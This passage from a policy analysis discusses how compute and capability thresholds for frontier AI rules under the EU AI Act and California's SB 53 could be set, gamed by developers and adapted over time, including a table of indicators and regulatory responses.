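*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a capability threshold could work. A regulator would combine a model's scores on several benchmarks, using weights from a statistical analysis of how the scores vary together, and compare the total with a reference model's. The regulator would choose the reference model and update the method every six months.

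The choice of reference model raises the same problem. If the regulator keeps the same one for years, most new models will eventually surpass it. If the regulator always picks a recent leader, C's model can fall outside the rules, just as it can under a relative compute threshold.

Developers could also make their models score low on purpose, and Hobbhahn and colleagues want safeguards against this. Comparing a model's scores with its reported compute would help. Erben and colleagues would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, since the developer may have reported too little. A model that performs unusually badly for its compute also deserves investigation, since the developer may have deliberately lowered its scores. To pass both checks, a developer would have to understate the model's ability as well as its compute, which is hard for a company that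 is also trying to sell the model.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the AI Act's reliance on one-dimensional compute thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality. Adding criteria can widen or narrow a law's scope, depending on whether developers must meet all of them or just one. SB 53's heavier tier requires both compute and revenue, so a developer that falls short on either is exempt from that tier. The AI Act covers a model if it passes the compute threshold or if the Commission designates it, so the Commission could still designate F, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, after raising the threshold to 10^26.

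### The price of staying below a threshold

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", where companies could stop training just short of 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million.

Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much capability a developer would lose by using the first tactic. A developer that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 would lose about as much capability as the frontier gains in a week. A developer that planned 2 × 10^26 and stopped at the same point would lose about 11 weeks of frontier progress. The loss therefore grows with how far the planned run exceeds the threshold. Tiers reduce the incentive to avoid a threshold, because each step up adds fewer duties than a single threshold would.

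The scope of the rules also depends on how compute is counted. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model from a distilled model's total, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets them as including it. The Commission could settle the point by rewording the guidelines, without a delegated act.

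### Adaptive policy pathways

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for planning under deep uncertainty and applies it to water management in the Rhine delta. Planners estimate each measure's *tipping point*, the conditions under which it will stop meeting its goal. They then map which measures could follow and which choices would close off others. Like Dewar's method, this one uses signposts, but it also puts the responses in order.

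For frontier rules, a pathway could look like this. The times are rough estimates, based on cases such as iPadOS and SB 53.

| What the indicators show | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage falls because strong models are outside the definition | Designate them, then amend the definition | About 14 months to designate and comply; nine months or more for a delegated act; a year or more for a state law |
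| Coverage falls because developers ignore the rules | Test their models through cloud companies; approach their home governments | Weeks for tests; possibly years for diplomacy |
| The regulated set outgrows the regulator's staff | Raise the threshold or add a lighter tier | Nine months or more in the EU; a year or more in a state |
| The lag shrinks below three months | Apply reporting duties as soon as an investigation opens | Days, if the law already allows it |
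| Use shifts to outside models | Add duties for hosts and deployers | One to three years |
| Compute becomes less concentrated | Register more developers; collect reports from compute providers | A year or more |
| A dangerous ability becomes cheap | Pay for defences | Months for screening DNA orders; years for treatments |
| An outside model reaches a dangerous level | Impose emergency duties and warn defenders | Days, if the law already allows it |

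September's coverage of 63% could belong in either of the first two rows. Epoch estimates that earlier models from Moonshot and Z.ai were below the EU's threshold, and nobody has shown that the rules can bind Chinese developers. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would not help with either problem.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress might have to undo a mistaken increase. Requiring short reports from every developer above 10^25 FLOP would make it easier to correct a threshold of 10^26 that proved too high, because the regulator would already know which developers to add.

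### Predictability for developers and speed for regulators

Developers have good reason to want stable rules. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run takes two to six months, so a sudden change could take effect partway through one. They suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, set a minimum period between changes and keep an emergency procedure for breakthroughs.

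How much notice a developer needs of a new rule depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a developer has already spent $280 million on a training run. It can afford to file reports that cost $1 million a year, but a rule that stopped it from releasing the model could ruin the company. Regulators could therefore extend reporting duties quickly and give longer notice of duties that can block a release, except in an emergency.

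*Trust but Verify* describes the wider dilemma that acting too early can entrench bad policy, while waiting can leave society exposed. Covering a developer by mistake is easier to correct than leaving one out, because a regulator can release a developer but can't recall weights that an uncovered developer has published. That favours a fast procedure for adding developers and a slower one for releasing them.

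A fast procedure also gives officials more room for error or favouritism. A legislature could limit this by making emergency designations expire after six months unless the regulator publishes its evidence and renews them.
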